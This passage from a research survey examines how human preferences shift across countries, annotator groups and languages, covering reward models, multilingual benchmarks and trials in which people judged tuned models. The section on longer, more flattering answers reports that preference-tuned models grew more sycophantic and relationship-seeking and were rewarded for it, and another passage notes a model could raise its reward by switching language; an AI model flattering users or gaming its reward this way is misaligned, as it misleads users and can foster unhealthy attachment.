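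The three training methods gave win rates close to chance with either set of ordinary answers, but around 70% to 90% with contrasting answers. Contrasting answers from a single model worked much better than ordinary answers from 21 models, and they helped with all four values, including the two that the models already favoured.

The same judge labelled the training data and graded the results, so its errors could have raised the win rates. On 120 hand-labelled comparisons, it was right 86% of the time for traditional against secular-rational values and 78% for survival against self-expression. Its errors matter more for the win rates than for the comparison between the three sets of answers, since it graded all three. The experiment also used no human preferences, which is a more serious limit. It therefore can't show how much Brazilians and Americans differ, though it does show that DPO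 can't learn a difference in values from answers that don't vary in values.

A robust method might do well on a held-out country in PRISM simply because the answers shown to people there left little room for disagreement. Community Alignment partly avoids this problem, since the first turn of every conversation offers three contrasting answers and one ordinary one. But it may overstate how much countries disagree. Users of a finished product mostly see ordinary answers, and two countries that disagree about deliberately contrasting answers may agree about ordinary ones.

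### Reward models for seven countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* presents SCPO, a method trained and tested on human preferences from named countries. It produces a separate reward model for each of seven countries in PRISM: Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The study excludes the United States and the United Kingdom, which it treats as representing majority opinion, and other countries that had too few participants.

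SCPO starts from a general reward model, which supplies a score gap $M$ for every pair in the country's data. The gap is positive when the general model agrees with the annotator. The method then takes two steps:

1. It drops the pairs on which the general model agrees with the annotator clearly enough, because they teach the country's model little that is new.
2. It gives each remaining pair the weight $\min(e^{M/\beta},\,1)$, where $\beta$ here controls how sharply the weight falls, and trains on the weighted pairs.

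If a Chilean annotator prefers answer 2 to the mother-in-law question and the general model scores answer 1 higher by 1.10, the record gets a weight of one third at $\beta = 1$. If the gap is only 0.2, the weight is 0.82. This weighting assumes that a mild disagreement probably reflects a cultural difference, while a strong one is more likely to be a mistake or an extreme view. One of the most extreme disagreements in the data involves an answer about slicing a cheesecake that ends in stray computer code.

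The team assigned 85% of each country's participants to training and 15% to testing. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven countries, in percent, for an older general model from the OpenAssistant project and a newer one, Tülu 3. The middle column covers only test pairs where the country's people disagreed with the OpenAssistant model.

| Training on the country's data | OpenAssistant, all pairs | OpenAssistant, disputed pairs | Tülu 3, all pairs |
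|---|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.55 | 0 by definition | 62.55 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.12 | 27.37 | 62.86 |
| Filtering only | 46.87 | 63.01 | 39.11 |
| More weight on disagreements | 56.62 | 46.70 | 61.78 |
| Less weight on disagreements | 61.13 | 18.21 | 63.01 |
| Full SCPO | 62.72 | 40.57 | 61.36 |
| Full SCPO, tuned settings | 63.42 | 28.69 | 61.79 |

With OpenAssistant, tuned SCPO beats ordinary fine-tuning by 1.3 points. With Tülu 3, the full method does worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and the version without filtering is better by only 0.15 points.

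Even SCPO's 1.3-point advantage is uncertain. The paper mentions no separate validation set, and it reports accuracy for different settings on the same pairs as the main results. The settings labelled as tuned are the ones that did best on those pairs, so the comparison favours SCPO. The test sets are also small. The published percentages imply 122 pairs for Mexico, 462 for Chile and about 2,265 for all seven countries. If two models give different answers on 15% of pairs, detecting a 1.3-point advantage takes about 7,000 independent comparisons.

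SCPO's largest gain, 6.7 points in Mexico, amounts to about eight more correct pairs out of 122, which may have come from six people or fewer. The paper's error bars don't reflect this, because they measure only how much results vary between training runs with different random seeds.

The effect of country data on Tülu 3, the newer general model, is perhaps more informative. Ordinary fine-tuning improved it by 0.3 points on average and not at all in Chile. Perhaps people in these countries differ little from those whose preferences Tülu 3 had already learned, or perhaps PRISM has too little data, or too little variety in its answers, to show the difference. OpenAssistant gained 3.6 points from the same data, but that doesn't settle the question, because a weak model would improve with PRISM data from any country. Testing the Chilean model on Mexican participants would separate the effect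 of learning a country's preferences from the effect of training on PRISM data in general, but the published tables report each country's model only on participants from that country.

With SCPO, the match with national opinion on GlobalOpinionQA also rose, from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. The test covered only Australia, Canada, Chile and Mexico, where SCPO had done best on PRISM. Australia's score fell slightly, while the other three rose by nine points each and ended within a point of one another. These similar gains suggest that a common cause, such as less extreme scores, is more likely than the model having learned three national outlooks. The comparison also leaves out ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain may not be specific to SCPO.

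### A hint about robust reweighting

The table's row for more weight on disagreements is relevant to robust training, though the paper does not discuss this. This variant weights each pair by $\max(e^{-M},\,1)$. KL DPO with a temperature of 1 uses weights proportional to $e^{\text{loss}} = 1+e^{-M}$, where $M$ is the score gap of the model in training. Both schemes give a pair that the model gets wrong by 1.10 three times the weight of a pair that it gets right by 1.10.

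On PRISM, this kind of weighting lowered OpenAssistant's overall accuracy by 5.5 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but raised its accuracy on the disputed pairs by 19 points. With Tülu 3, overall accuracy fell by 1.1 points. A robust method is expected to make roughly this trade-off. The SCPO paper treats the trade-off as a fault and weights disagreements in the opposite direction, because its goal is a model for the country that supplied the data.

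The parallel is only approximate. KL DPO recalculates its weights as the model improves, while these weights stay fixed, and fixed weights probably make the loss of accuracy worse. The disputed pairs also include careless clicks and the general model's plain errors, as well as differences in taste. They therefore don't represent a population, and the 19 points on those pairs is not an estimate of what a robust method would gain in a new country.

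### Annotator groups and other training choices

Ali and colleagues tuned models on ratings from one group at a time, using the same number of ratings for each group. They repeated this with seven base models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o mini scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

Models tuned with DPO on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those tuned on men's. Models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher on emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those tuned on Black participants'. Conservatives and Black participants gave higher marks for emotional awareness, but their ratings produced models that scored lower on it. One possible reason is that generous raters give good and mediocre answers similar marks, so training has less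 information to tell them apart.

These results do not show that liberals or White people make better annotators, because GPT-4o mini applied one standard of emotional awareness to every model, and that standard may be closer to some groups' than to others'. Black users might well prefer the model tuned on Black participants' ratings. Testing this would require members of each group to judge the tuned models, which the study did not ask them to do.

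Other training decisions had larger effects. The next table shows how much tuning reduced toxicity, in the same points, under different ways of handling disagreement between raters.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Average the ratings | 22.9 |
| Majority vote | 15.8 |
| One rating chosen at random | 14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous answers | 3.9 |

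Using all the ratings instead of a majority vote improved the result by 8.4 points, more than twice the effect of the raters' gender. Keeping every rating also gives more training records, about 5,500 instead of 1,761, but this can't be the main reason for the difference, because averaging the ratings did nearly as well with one record per answer. Using only the answers that all raters agreed on did badly, partly because there were so few of them, around 260 if the usual rate of disagreement applied. Reducing the rating scale from five levels to two cut the improvement from 24.2 to 19.8 points.

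Comparisons between plain and robust DPO should therefore also hold these choices fixed, because their effect could easily exceed the one under study.

### Tests on a held-out group

None of the studies discussed so far trains a robust method on some of the countries or age groups in PRISM or Community Alignment and tests it on another. Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang simulated their shifts, Ramesh and colleagues tested on countries that were also in training, and SCPO is not a distributionally robust method. These studies therefore do not measure $\Delta_{\text{target}}$, a robust method's advantage over plain DPO, in a human population that supplied no training data. Other papers may contain such a test.

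Lack of data no longer explains this, because the balanced part of Community Alignment has about 440 people per country, if they are evenly spread. A researcher could train plain DPO and KL DPO on four countries and test both on the fifth. Under the same assumptions as before (a correlation of 0.1 between one person's choices, and disagreement between the models on 15% of pairs), 440 people making the typical 67 comparisons each would be enough to detect an advantage of about 1.7 points. Showing that the advantage is larger in the fifth country than in the other four would require a difference of about 2.5 points.

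The same data would support a test by age, with a model trained on Americans under 55 and tested on older Americans. This would keep the country the same, and the prompts that at least ten people judged could help separate taste from subject matter. Countries are harder to isolate because most of the five have their own language. Holding out Brazil would remove the Portuguese data from training, so a model could fail there because it had learned nothing about answers in Portuguese, even if Brazilians wanted the same things as everyone else.

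## Shift between languages

When a product moves into another language, its users change, and the new users may prefer different answers. The model's answers also change, because it may be less fluent or emphasize different points. The reward model or model judge that scores those answers may also be less accurate in the new language than in English. Only a change in how people choose between the same two answers counts as a preference shift.

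### How misreading can look like a difference in taste

Suppose a developer tests a reward model on American and Hindi-speaking users, and that in both populations 80% of people side with their group's majority on every pair of answers. In English, the reward model picks the majority's answer on 95% of pairs. It therefore predicts an individual's choice

0.95 × 80% + 0.05 × 20% = 77% of the time.

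For Hindi speakers, the figure is only 65%. One possible reason is that they have exactly the same tastes as Americans, but the reward model misreads so much Hindi that it finds the majority's answer on only 75% of pairs:

0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

Alternatively, the reward model may read Hindi perfectly well, while the Hindi-speaking majority prefers the opposite answer on 22% of pairs. On those pairs the reward model is right only 23% of the time, which gives

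0.78 × 77% + 0.22 × 23% ≈ 65%.

The developer sees accuracy fall from 77% to 65% whether the reward model misreads Hindi or Hindi speakers have different tastes. More Hindi training text would help with the first problem but not the second. The developer can find the cause by translating the Hindi pairs into English and scoring them again. If the translation is faithful, accuracy returns to 77% if the model was misreading Hindi and stays at 65% if tastes differ.

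### What translated labels can test

The cheapest way to make a Hindi test set is to translate an English one and keep its labels. In the notation used earlier, this assumes that

$$P(s \mid x^{\text{hi}}, y_1^{\text{hi}}, y_2^{\text{hi}}) = P(s \mid x^{\text{en}}, y_1^{\text{en}}, y_2^{\text{en}})$$

where the superscripts mark the Hindi and English versions. The preference shift is zero by construction, whatever Hindi speakers think. The test shows whether a reward model can still recognize, in Hindi, the answer that the English labels favour. That is a useful measure of competence, but it penalizes a model for knowing its users. If Hindi-speaking majorities differ from American ones on 22% of pairs, a reward model that matched every Hindi-speaking majority would score 78% against labels taken from American majorities. One that simply reproduced American taste would score 100%.

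*TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) warns that translation can also introduce errors and "translationese", the stilted wording common in translated text. A reward model may then lose points for preferring the answer that was translated better.

The alternatives differ in what they hold fixed:

| Test data | People's preferences | Answers | What a difference between languages can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
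| English pairs and labels, translated | the same by construction | the same | misreading or bad translation |
| Prompts, answers and judgements from native speakers | can differ | differ | any of the three changes |
| The same pairs, translated and judged by native speakers of each language | can differ | the same | for people's choices, taste or wording |
| The same pairs, judged in both languages by bilingual people | same people | the same | for people's choices, wording or inconsistency |

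Native prompts and judgements come closest to real use, so they are the right test of whether a product works in a language, but they can't show why it fails. A study with bilingual judges can isolate the effect of language, since the person and the content stay the same. But people also change their minds when they see a pair twice in one language. In the small retest described earlier, they repeated their choice 68% of the time. A bilingual study therefore needs to repeat some pairs in the same language as a baseline. Distinguishing 68% agreement within a language from 60% across languages would take about 560 independent judgements of each kind, or about 80 people with 20 pairs each under the earlier assumption about clustering. Even then, bilingual people may have more similar tastes than monolingual speakers do.

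### M-RewardBench and its successors

The first large multilingual test of reward models used preference labels carried over from English. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. RewardBench is an English set of about 3,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The team removed items that depend on English, such as requests for rhymes, and tested more than 20 models. Language models prompted to act as judges scored 3 points lower on average than in English, while trained reward models and models tuned with DPO scored more than 8 points lower.

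The losses varied with the task. For the ten best models, they averaged 6.2 points on ordinary chat and 2.3 on reasoning. Tülu 2 13B, a DPO-tuned model, lost 20 points on chat but gained one on reasoning. The labels stayed the same across languages, so these results are not evidence that preferences differ. Some of the loss also reflects translation quality rather than the reward models, since replacing Google Translate with a weaker system lowered scores by a further 1 to 3 points.

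Gureja and colleagues also asked native speakers to judge a sample of the translated pairs. At first the speakers agreed with the English labels on 84% of pairs in Hindi, 87% in Indonesian and 80% in Spanish. After the team filtered items, talked to the annotators and updated labels, agreement rose to between 94% and 98%. The team attributes most of the disagreement to annotators who chose a helpful but harmful answer where the benchmark rewards a refusal. Correcting those choices makes sense in a safety test with a fixed standard, but in a test of preferences it would remove the differences the test is meant to measure. One disputed Indonesian item is a question about herbal remedies for anxiety. One answer offers guidance and the other declines, and reasonable people could prefer either. English speakers might also have rejected some of these labels, so the initial disagreement doesn't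 measure a difference between countries. Gureja and colleagues state that the benchmark does not explicitly test cultural preferences.

Several later benchmarks still rely on translation. According to *mR3* (2025), MM-Eval covers 18 languages in its main part and 122 in an additional part. It translates its prompts but has models write the answers in each language. *Lost in Translation* (2026) takes an English benchmark for judges of answers about images and translates it into 25 languages. Two successors from 2025 start from local material instead.

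*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, which covers ten cultures, each with its own language. Its 8,576 prompts concern local customs, values, safety and idioms. For each prompt, strong models wrote the right answer using a correct cultural reference, and a wider range of models wrote three wrong answers using deliberately mismatched references. Whether an answer is labelled right or wrong therefore depends on how it was generated. GPT-4o checked every set of answers, and people checked 200 sets per culture, with over 80% agreement.

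*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) made more use of native speakers. Its dataset has 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties, including separate sets for South American and European Portuguese. Native speakers from each region translated prompt templates and filled in local details such as a national holiday. Models then wrote the answers, and at least three local annotators graded each pair.

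| Benchmark | Languages | Prompts and answers | Source of labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-RewardBench (2024) | 23 | translated from English | English labels, some revised after native speakers' checks | 3 points below English for prompted judges, over 8 for other types |
| CARB (2025) | 10 | local topics, answers by models | the way the answers were made, with human checks on samples | best model: 71.5% in English, 70–83% elsewhere |
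| MENLO (2025) | 47 varieties | templates localized by native speakers, answers by models | native speakers from the region | best untrained judge: 59% across win, loss and tie |

The accuracy column shows no steady trend because the tasks differ. CARB's questions have four options and vary by culture, so a model can score lower in English just because the English questions are harder. Still, the type of model matters here, as it did in 2024. Qwen3-235B, a general model used as a judge, averaged 6 points higher in other languages than in English, while INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a trained reward model, averaged 7 points lower. Values were the hardest of the four subjects.

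MENLO's labels come from the right people but measure something narrower than which reply those people would like to receive. Annotators followed detailed rubrics for fluency, tone and local accuracy, designed to reduce subjectivity. Their agreement was very high (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, compared with 0.38 for both men and women in Ali and colleagues' toxicity ratings). Rubrics that produce such agreement probably also suppress some differences in taste.

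CARB provides some evidence that competence in a language and fit with its culture are separate. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tuned the same language model separately with each of 17 reward models, then tested the results on cultural tasks. The reward models' scores on M-RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in the tuned models' performance, while their scores on CARB explained more than 60%. GPT-4o may account for part of CARB's advantage, since it translated many of CARB's prompts, checked its labels and graded two of the three cultural tasks.

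### The same answer with a higher score

A reward model can be accurate in two languages and still score the same content higher in one of them. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck et al., 2026) tested eight reward models and model judges on identical content from M-RewardBench in 23 languages, including the English original. Versions in Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic scored higher than those in English, Italian and French. Among the judges, the gap was about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. For reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of web text was −0.81, so languages with less text tended to get higher scores.

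One question is why free speech leads to hate speech. The preferred answer challenges the premise, and the rejected one accepts it. The reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B ranked the two correctly in both English and Ukrainian. But it scored the rejected answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so with one cutoff for all languages, that answer failed in English and passed in Ukrainian. Across all safety questions, 23% of English answers and 67% of Ukrainian ones passed. No Ukrainians rated these answers, but a company that used such scores to estimate satisfaction might conclude that Ukrainians are easier to please.

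A constant bonus for a language is harmless when both answers in a pair are in that language, because it cancels out. It matters when developers apply a cutoff, compare average scores between countries, or use reinforcement learning, where a model might raise its reward by changing language. Whitehouse and colleagues also got better results from comparisons than from separate scores. GPT-4.1 matched their annotators' preferences 59% of the time when it saw both answers together and 42% when it graded them one by one.

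Translation may explain part of the pattern. Only the English text in M-RewardBench is original. Its makers used Google Translate for the other languages, although Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as professionally translated. Translation cannot by itself explain why Hindi scores so much higher than Italian, since both are translations. Zhou and colleagues also found that answers tended to score higher when the text was less predictable to the underlying model, but language still made a difference after they allowed for this.

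### Tuning in one language and testing in another

Preference tuning in English carries over to other languages to some extent. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) trained reward models on English preferences from three Reddit forums, on legal advice, science and simple explanations, and tested them on pairs from the same forums machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Averaged over the nine combinations, accuracy rose from 56% for the base model to 62%. The gain ranged from nothing for science questions in Korean to 17 points for simple explanations in Chinese. The test labels came from the original English data, so the result shows that a reward model can recognize Reddit users' preferences in translated text, but not that it matches the preferences of people who speak those languages, which might differ.

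Other studies use a model's preferences to train models in new languages. Many start from UltraFeedback, an English dataset labeled by GPT-4. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses a newer OpenAI model to translate 3,000 UltraFeedback records into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali, and keeps the original preference labels. The Swahili labels are therefore GPT-4's choices between English answers, not the choices of Swahili speakers. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) translates only the prompts and derives preferences from the log-probabilities of a model already tuned with DPO on English data. Gureja and colleagues describe earlier work in which ChatGPT, a translation model or a company's reward model supplied the ranking.

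*CroCo* (2026) uses no preference labels in the target languages. A model answers prompts in seven languages, a reward model trained only on English scores the answers, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. Performance improved in most languages. In one variation, the prompt and the rejected answer shared a language and the preferred answer was in another. Results then fell in six of the seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French. Such pairs teach the model to reply in a language the user didn't choose. The evaluation used standard language tasks, so the gains are in competence.

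Preference labels from models can be close to native speakers' judgements. Jin and colleagues had models generate Chinese prompts, answers and preferences, then asked three native speakers to judge 300 of the answer pairs. The speakers agreed with GPT-4 more often (84% of the time) than with one another (78% on average). But all three were doctoral students with interests in computer science, and the prompts came from a list of university subjects, where one answer is often more correct than the other. The six models compared agreed with each other about 90% to 96% of the time, so using more models as annotators would add little of the variety found among people.

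A test of preference transfer needs choices made by speakers of the target language. Community Alignment includes such choices for French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. Its annotators in France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers, but they also had to know some English because the task instructions were in English. This excluded people who speak only Portuguese, for whom the language of training might matter most.

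### Models' values in five languages

The change in what models write has been easier to measure. Zhang and colleagues, who built Community Alignment, gave their 21 models professional translations of the everyday requests from the YouGov survey and sampled 20 answers per request from each model. In French, Italian and Portuguese, most models' average scores stayed secular-rational and self-expressive, as in English, but were somewhat more spread out. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

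When Llama 3.1 8B was asked for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, its English answer discussed civic engagement and inclusivity. Its Hindi answer stressed that Wikipedia is free and neutral and saves time. Part of this difference may come from the model's weaker Hindi. The Hindi answer is a plain list, and a model with less command of a language may stick to practical points.

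Errors by the judge are a less likely explanation. GPT-4o classified the prepared replies almost as accurately in Hindi as in English (88% and 89% for survival against self-expression, and 80% in both languages for the other dimension). It also compared each answer with a balanced reply to the same request, which should remove any general tendency to score Hindi answers higher. But similar accuracy doesn't rule out errors biased in different directions in the two languages.

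Differences in models' answers between languages can look like differences in people's preferences. Suppose 60% of people in each of two countries would choose a traditional answer whenever one is available. If 15% of the answer sets in English and 40% of those in Hindi contain one, people will choose a traditional answer 9% of the time in English and 24% of the time in Hindi. A reward model trained on these records could learn that Hindi speakers are more traditional, even though the two populations have the same preferences.

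The survey avoided this problem because people in every country chose among the same four replies, which translators had put into the local language. Americans chose Llama's default reply 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Translation might have made the default reply less appealing, but it can hardly explain the whole gap between India and the United States, because half the Indian participants read the replies in English. If those participants had chosen the default as often as Americans did, the Hindi readers would have chosen it only 9% of the time, well below the 25% expected from random clicking. Careless answers could explain some of the gap, since they pull every country's figure towards 25%. The rest looks like a preference shift on nearly identical items, though the survey's two main value dimensions don't explain it.

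### English and Hindi within India

India is the only one of the five countries where participants used two languages, so the languages can be compared within a single country. The survey had about 1,500 participants in each language, and each made 20 choices, which is enough to detect even small differences. However, the two groups may differ in more than language, because survey participants chose their language themselves and Community Alignment's annotators in India worked in whichever of the two they knew better.

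People who choose English probably differ from those who choose Hindi in schooling, income and where they live. If English readers liked the default reply more, the reason could be the language, their education or their greater experience with chatbots. Researchers could compare people who are alike in age, gender, education and region, which the survey recorded. They could not do the same for anything the survey left out, such as how often someone uses English at work. The comparison can show whether the two groups of Indians prefer different replies, but not whether the same person would choose differently in the other language, because each participant saw only one language.

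A future survey could settle this by asking participants whether they read both English and Hindi comfortably, then randomly assigning those who do to one of the two languages.

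## Trials in which people judged the trained models

A method can predict stored choices correctly and still produce a bad language model, because the tuned model writes new answers that no annotator has judged. Suppose annotators preferred the firm script in the mother-in-law example. A model tuned on their choices might learn to favour firmness and write a script so blunt that the same annotators would reject it. Accuracy on the stored pairs would not reveal this, and a model judge might miss it too. Trials in which people read the tuned model's answers test every step from data to behaviour, so they give the most direct evidence on whether a gain in predicting choices also improves what the model writes.

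### The people and models in PRISM-X

For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited participants from the PRISM dataset again. In September 2025, about 22 months after the original study, 530 of the 1,500 participants returned for a session that took 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour. They resembled the original sample in age, gender and ethnicity, and had the same gaps in coverage. They came from 52 countries, but 42% were born in the United Kingdom or the United States, while three people were born in India, one in Japan and none in Brazil.

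Each participant compared four models:

- **Original:** Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as Meta released it, after Meta's own preference tuning.
- **Pooled:** the same model after plain DPO on the PRISM choices of all participants together.
- **Personalized:** the same model tuned on the same choices, with a short learned code for each participant.
- **Prompted:** a released Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions. The team randomly varied the model's size (8 or 70 billion parameters) and the description (demographics alone, or with a GPT-4o summary of the person's PRISM data). The four versions differed little, so the main analysis combines them.

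The personalized model reads the participant's code before the prompt, where it takes up the space of ten tokens. Let $u_i(y)$ be the amount by which tuning has raised the log-probability of answer $y$ when the model reads participant $i$'s code, and $u_0(y)$ the same amount with a generic code. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\big(\beta[u_i(y_w)-u_i(y_l)]\big)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\beta[u_0(y_w)-u_0(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

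where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts. The generic code is meant for people who supplied no training data. Every participant in the trial had a code of their own, so the trial did not test it.

The participants completed four rounds, each on a different topic. Three topics came from the original study (anything they liked, their values, and a controversial subject), and the fourth, emotional wellbeing, was new. In each round, participants wrote an opening message, saw a reply from each of the four models and picked the best. They then talked with the models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated them from 0 to 100. The models appeared in random positions under neutral labels that changed every round, so participants could not tell which was which.

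### Pooled tuning and personalization

The team turned the rankings into win rates with a Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to rankings.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled against original | 58% | 56–60% |
| Personalized against original | 59% | 57–60% |
| Prompted against original | 43% | 41–45% |
| Personalized against pooled | 51% | 49–53% |
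| Pooled against prompted | 64% | 62–66% |
| Personalized against prompted | 65% | 63–67% |

If the intervals treat each person's four rankings as independent, they are slightly too narrow. The within-person correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier would make them about 14% wider but would not change the order of the models.

Tuning on everyone's choices together produced about three quarters of the gain, without using any information about who was asking. On the 100-point scale, people rated this pooled model 4.3 points above the original and the personalized model 5.8 points above it. The 1.5-point difference between the two tuned models was statistically significant, but they were too close to separate in the rankings. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share many preferences, or that the returning participants may have raised the same topics in the same style as before, so that the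 pooled model could fit their tastes from the prompt alone.

We can't attribute the 58% to the diversity of PRISM's participants, because the trial had no fifth model tuned on the same number of choices from a narrower group, such as Americans. The trial does show that tuning still helped when it pooled the conflicting preferences of people from many countries.

Everyone in the trial had also supplied training data, so the trial did not test the models on a new population. It did test a shift in prompts, to the subject of emotional wellbeing, where the tuned models' advantage was not significantly different. This estimate is imprecise, with the pooled model's odds of ranking first, relative to the original's, changing by a factor of 0.96 (interval 0.72 to 1.28). Time had also passed between the two studies, and the share of participants who used language models daily had risen from 5% to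 32%. But 92% agreed that what they had written in 2023 about their ideal assistant still represented their preferences. People whose views had changed more may have been less likely to return.

The main results don't break down the 530 people's judgements by country or demographic group. Other researchers could do this, because the team has released the judgements with links to the original profiles. Only the British and American samples, with 114 and 109 people, are large enough to be much use. Under the same assumption about clustering, comparing them could reliably detect only a difference in win rate of about 11 points or more, which is larger than the pooled model's advantage over the original.

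### Longer, more flattering answers

Participants chose replies partly for their length. First replies averaged 306 characters from the original model, 355 from the two tuned models and 262 from the prompted one. Each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant picked the reply. At that rate, the tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply their odds by $1.57^{0.49}\approx 1.25$, compared with observed factors of 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalized one. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the original's, which would give a factor of 0.82, close to the observed 0.80.

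Length could therefore explain most of the pooled model's advantage in the opening round and nearly all of the prompted model's disadvantage. Kirk and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for length, the personalized model kept a clear advantage and the pooled model kept much less of one. Longer answers may be better because they contain more. But these replies were only about 45 to 60 words long, and ten extra words might not improve a product's answers if they already run to several paragraphs.

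Tuning also changed the models' manner. GPT-5.4 scored the replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, and a statistical model related each trait to people's ratings with length held fixed:

| Trait | Change with tuning | Rating points per point of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity (concrete, tailored content) | +0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Sycophancy (flattery, excessive agreement) | +0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
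| Relationship-seeking (acting as a friend) | +0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

People rated the two tuned models together about seven points higher than the other two. If the associations of flattery and friendliness with ratings are causal, which the trial can't establish, these two traits account for almost two of the seven points.

Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in a short test but may not benefit from them over months of use. They cite other experiments in which sycophantic models reduced prosocial behaviour, and in which repeated contact with relationship-seeking models led to emotional attachment. In the trial's conversations, a more sycophantic message from either the participant or the model predicted a more sycophantic reply from the other. Participants talked with the four models for minutes, so we can't infer from the trial which one they would want after a year.

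Robust DPO often moves a model less far towards the training preferences than plain DPO does. A robust model could therefore lose a two-minute trial because it flatters less, even if it suits a new population better. Researchers would need to measure length and sycophancy alongside the win rate to notice this.

### Simulated copies of the participants

PRISM-X also tested how well simulated users can stand in for real ones. The team prompted GPT-4o to act as each participant, using the person's demographics, stated values and description of an ideal assistant. In one version, the simulated user read the real person's four conversations and ranked them. In the other, it held its own four conversations on the assigned subject before ranking the models.

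As a group, the simulated users gave results similar to people's. The model strengths estimated from their judgments correlated at 0.98 or above with those estimated from people's judgments, although a correlation over four models is weak evidence. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the models in the same order as people did, but those who read the human conversations reversed the order of the pooled and personalized models.

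Individual rankings matched much less well. The study measures agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, the rankings agree on a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs. The table compares this agreement for several ways of predicting a person's ranking over 1,855 rounds. The second row is calculated from the human win rates above.

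| Prediction | Correct favourite among four | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% | 50% |
| The overall human ranking, for everyone | about 31% | 59% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| Simulated user, the person's conversations | 40% | 61% |
| The person's own 0–100 ratings | 69% | 79% |

The method in the second row uses no information about the individual, and it does about as well as the simulated users who held their own conversations. A developer wouldn't know the overall ranking in advance, so finding it by simulation is useful. But the profile added little information about how participants differ, which a test of preference shift depends on. The last row is a demanding standard, because people gave their ratings and rankings only minutes apart. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their choices after three days.

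Simulations can get the average right partly because simulated users, like people, preferred long, specific and sycophantic replies. Listing the models in random order also helps, because it cancels out the simulated users' strong bias based on list position when results are combined. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first model on the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. People ranked the model in each of the four positions best between 23% and 29% of the time.

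The simulated users' messages also varied far less than people's did, especially on emotional wellbeing. The simulated users favoured general topics such as remote work and universal basic income. Only real people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or British immigration. GPT-5.4 rated people's messages 7.3 out of 10 for naturalness and simulated ones 2.3. The simulated messages often repeated details from the person's profile word for word, which people rarely do.

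Simulation is more useful to developers choosing between methods when the expected gain is large. Simulated users correctly ranked the prompted model last, behind rivals that beat it by 14 to 30 points, but they could not reliably order the two tuned models, which were two points apart in a direct comparison. The gains that robust methods have shown over plain DPO are mostly small too, so simulated users may not rank those methods reliably either. If simulated Brazilians and Americans are more alike than real ones, a simulated shift between the two countries would also tend to be too small, making plain DPO look safer than it is. A personalization method could look better than it is if it learns to react to biographical details that real users never mention.

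These results come from a common but simple approach that uses a 2024 model and a written profile. Kirk and colleagues note that newer simulators, trained to match human behaviour, may do better.

### FSPO and its 50 human judges

In *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization), Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) trained a model entirely on simulated users' choices and then tested it on people. The model reads a few of a user's earlier choices, up to eight in the experiments, and learns to answer a new question the way that user would like. In one version, it first writes a description of the user based on those choices.

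The team started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. For the main test, language models invented 1,500 users from combinations of age, location and gender, and wrote their questions, the candidate answers and the choices. (One sentence of the paper calls these users real, but they are the invented ones.) With new simulated users and new questions, the tuned model beat the original Llama as follows:

| Method | Win rate with simulated users |
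|---|---|
| Earlier choices in the prompt, no tuning | 63.2% |
| IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

Singh and colleagues tested FSPO with 50 people recruited through Prolific, evenly split by gender and continent. Participants first chose between pairs of answers, and the model used these choices as examples. They then compared its answers to further questions with those of a baseline, with the questions and answers in random order. The trial used 11 questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers in 68.2% of comparisons with the original Llama and 72.3% of those with a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same data.

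The team's significance test treats the judgements as independent. Even if all 550 possible judgements, 11 from each person, went into the comparison with the original Llama, a within-person correlation of 0.1 would give the result a margin of error of about 5.5 points. FSPO would still clearly win, but its margin above a 50% win rate fell from about 33 points with simulated users to 18 with people.

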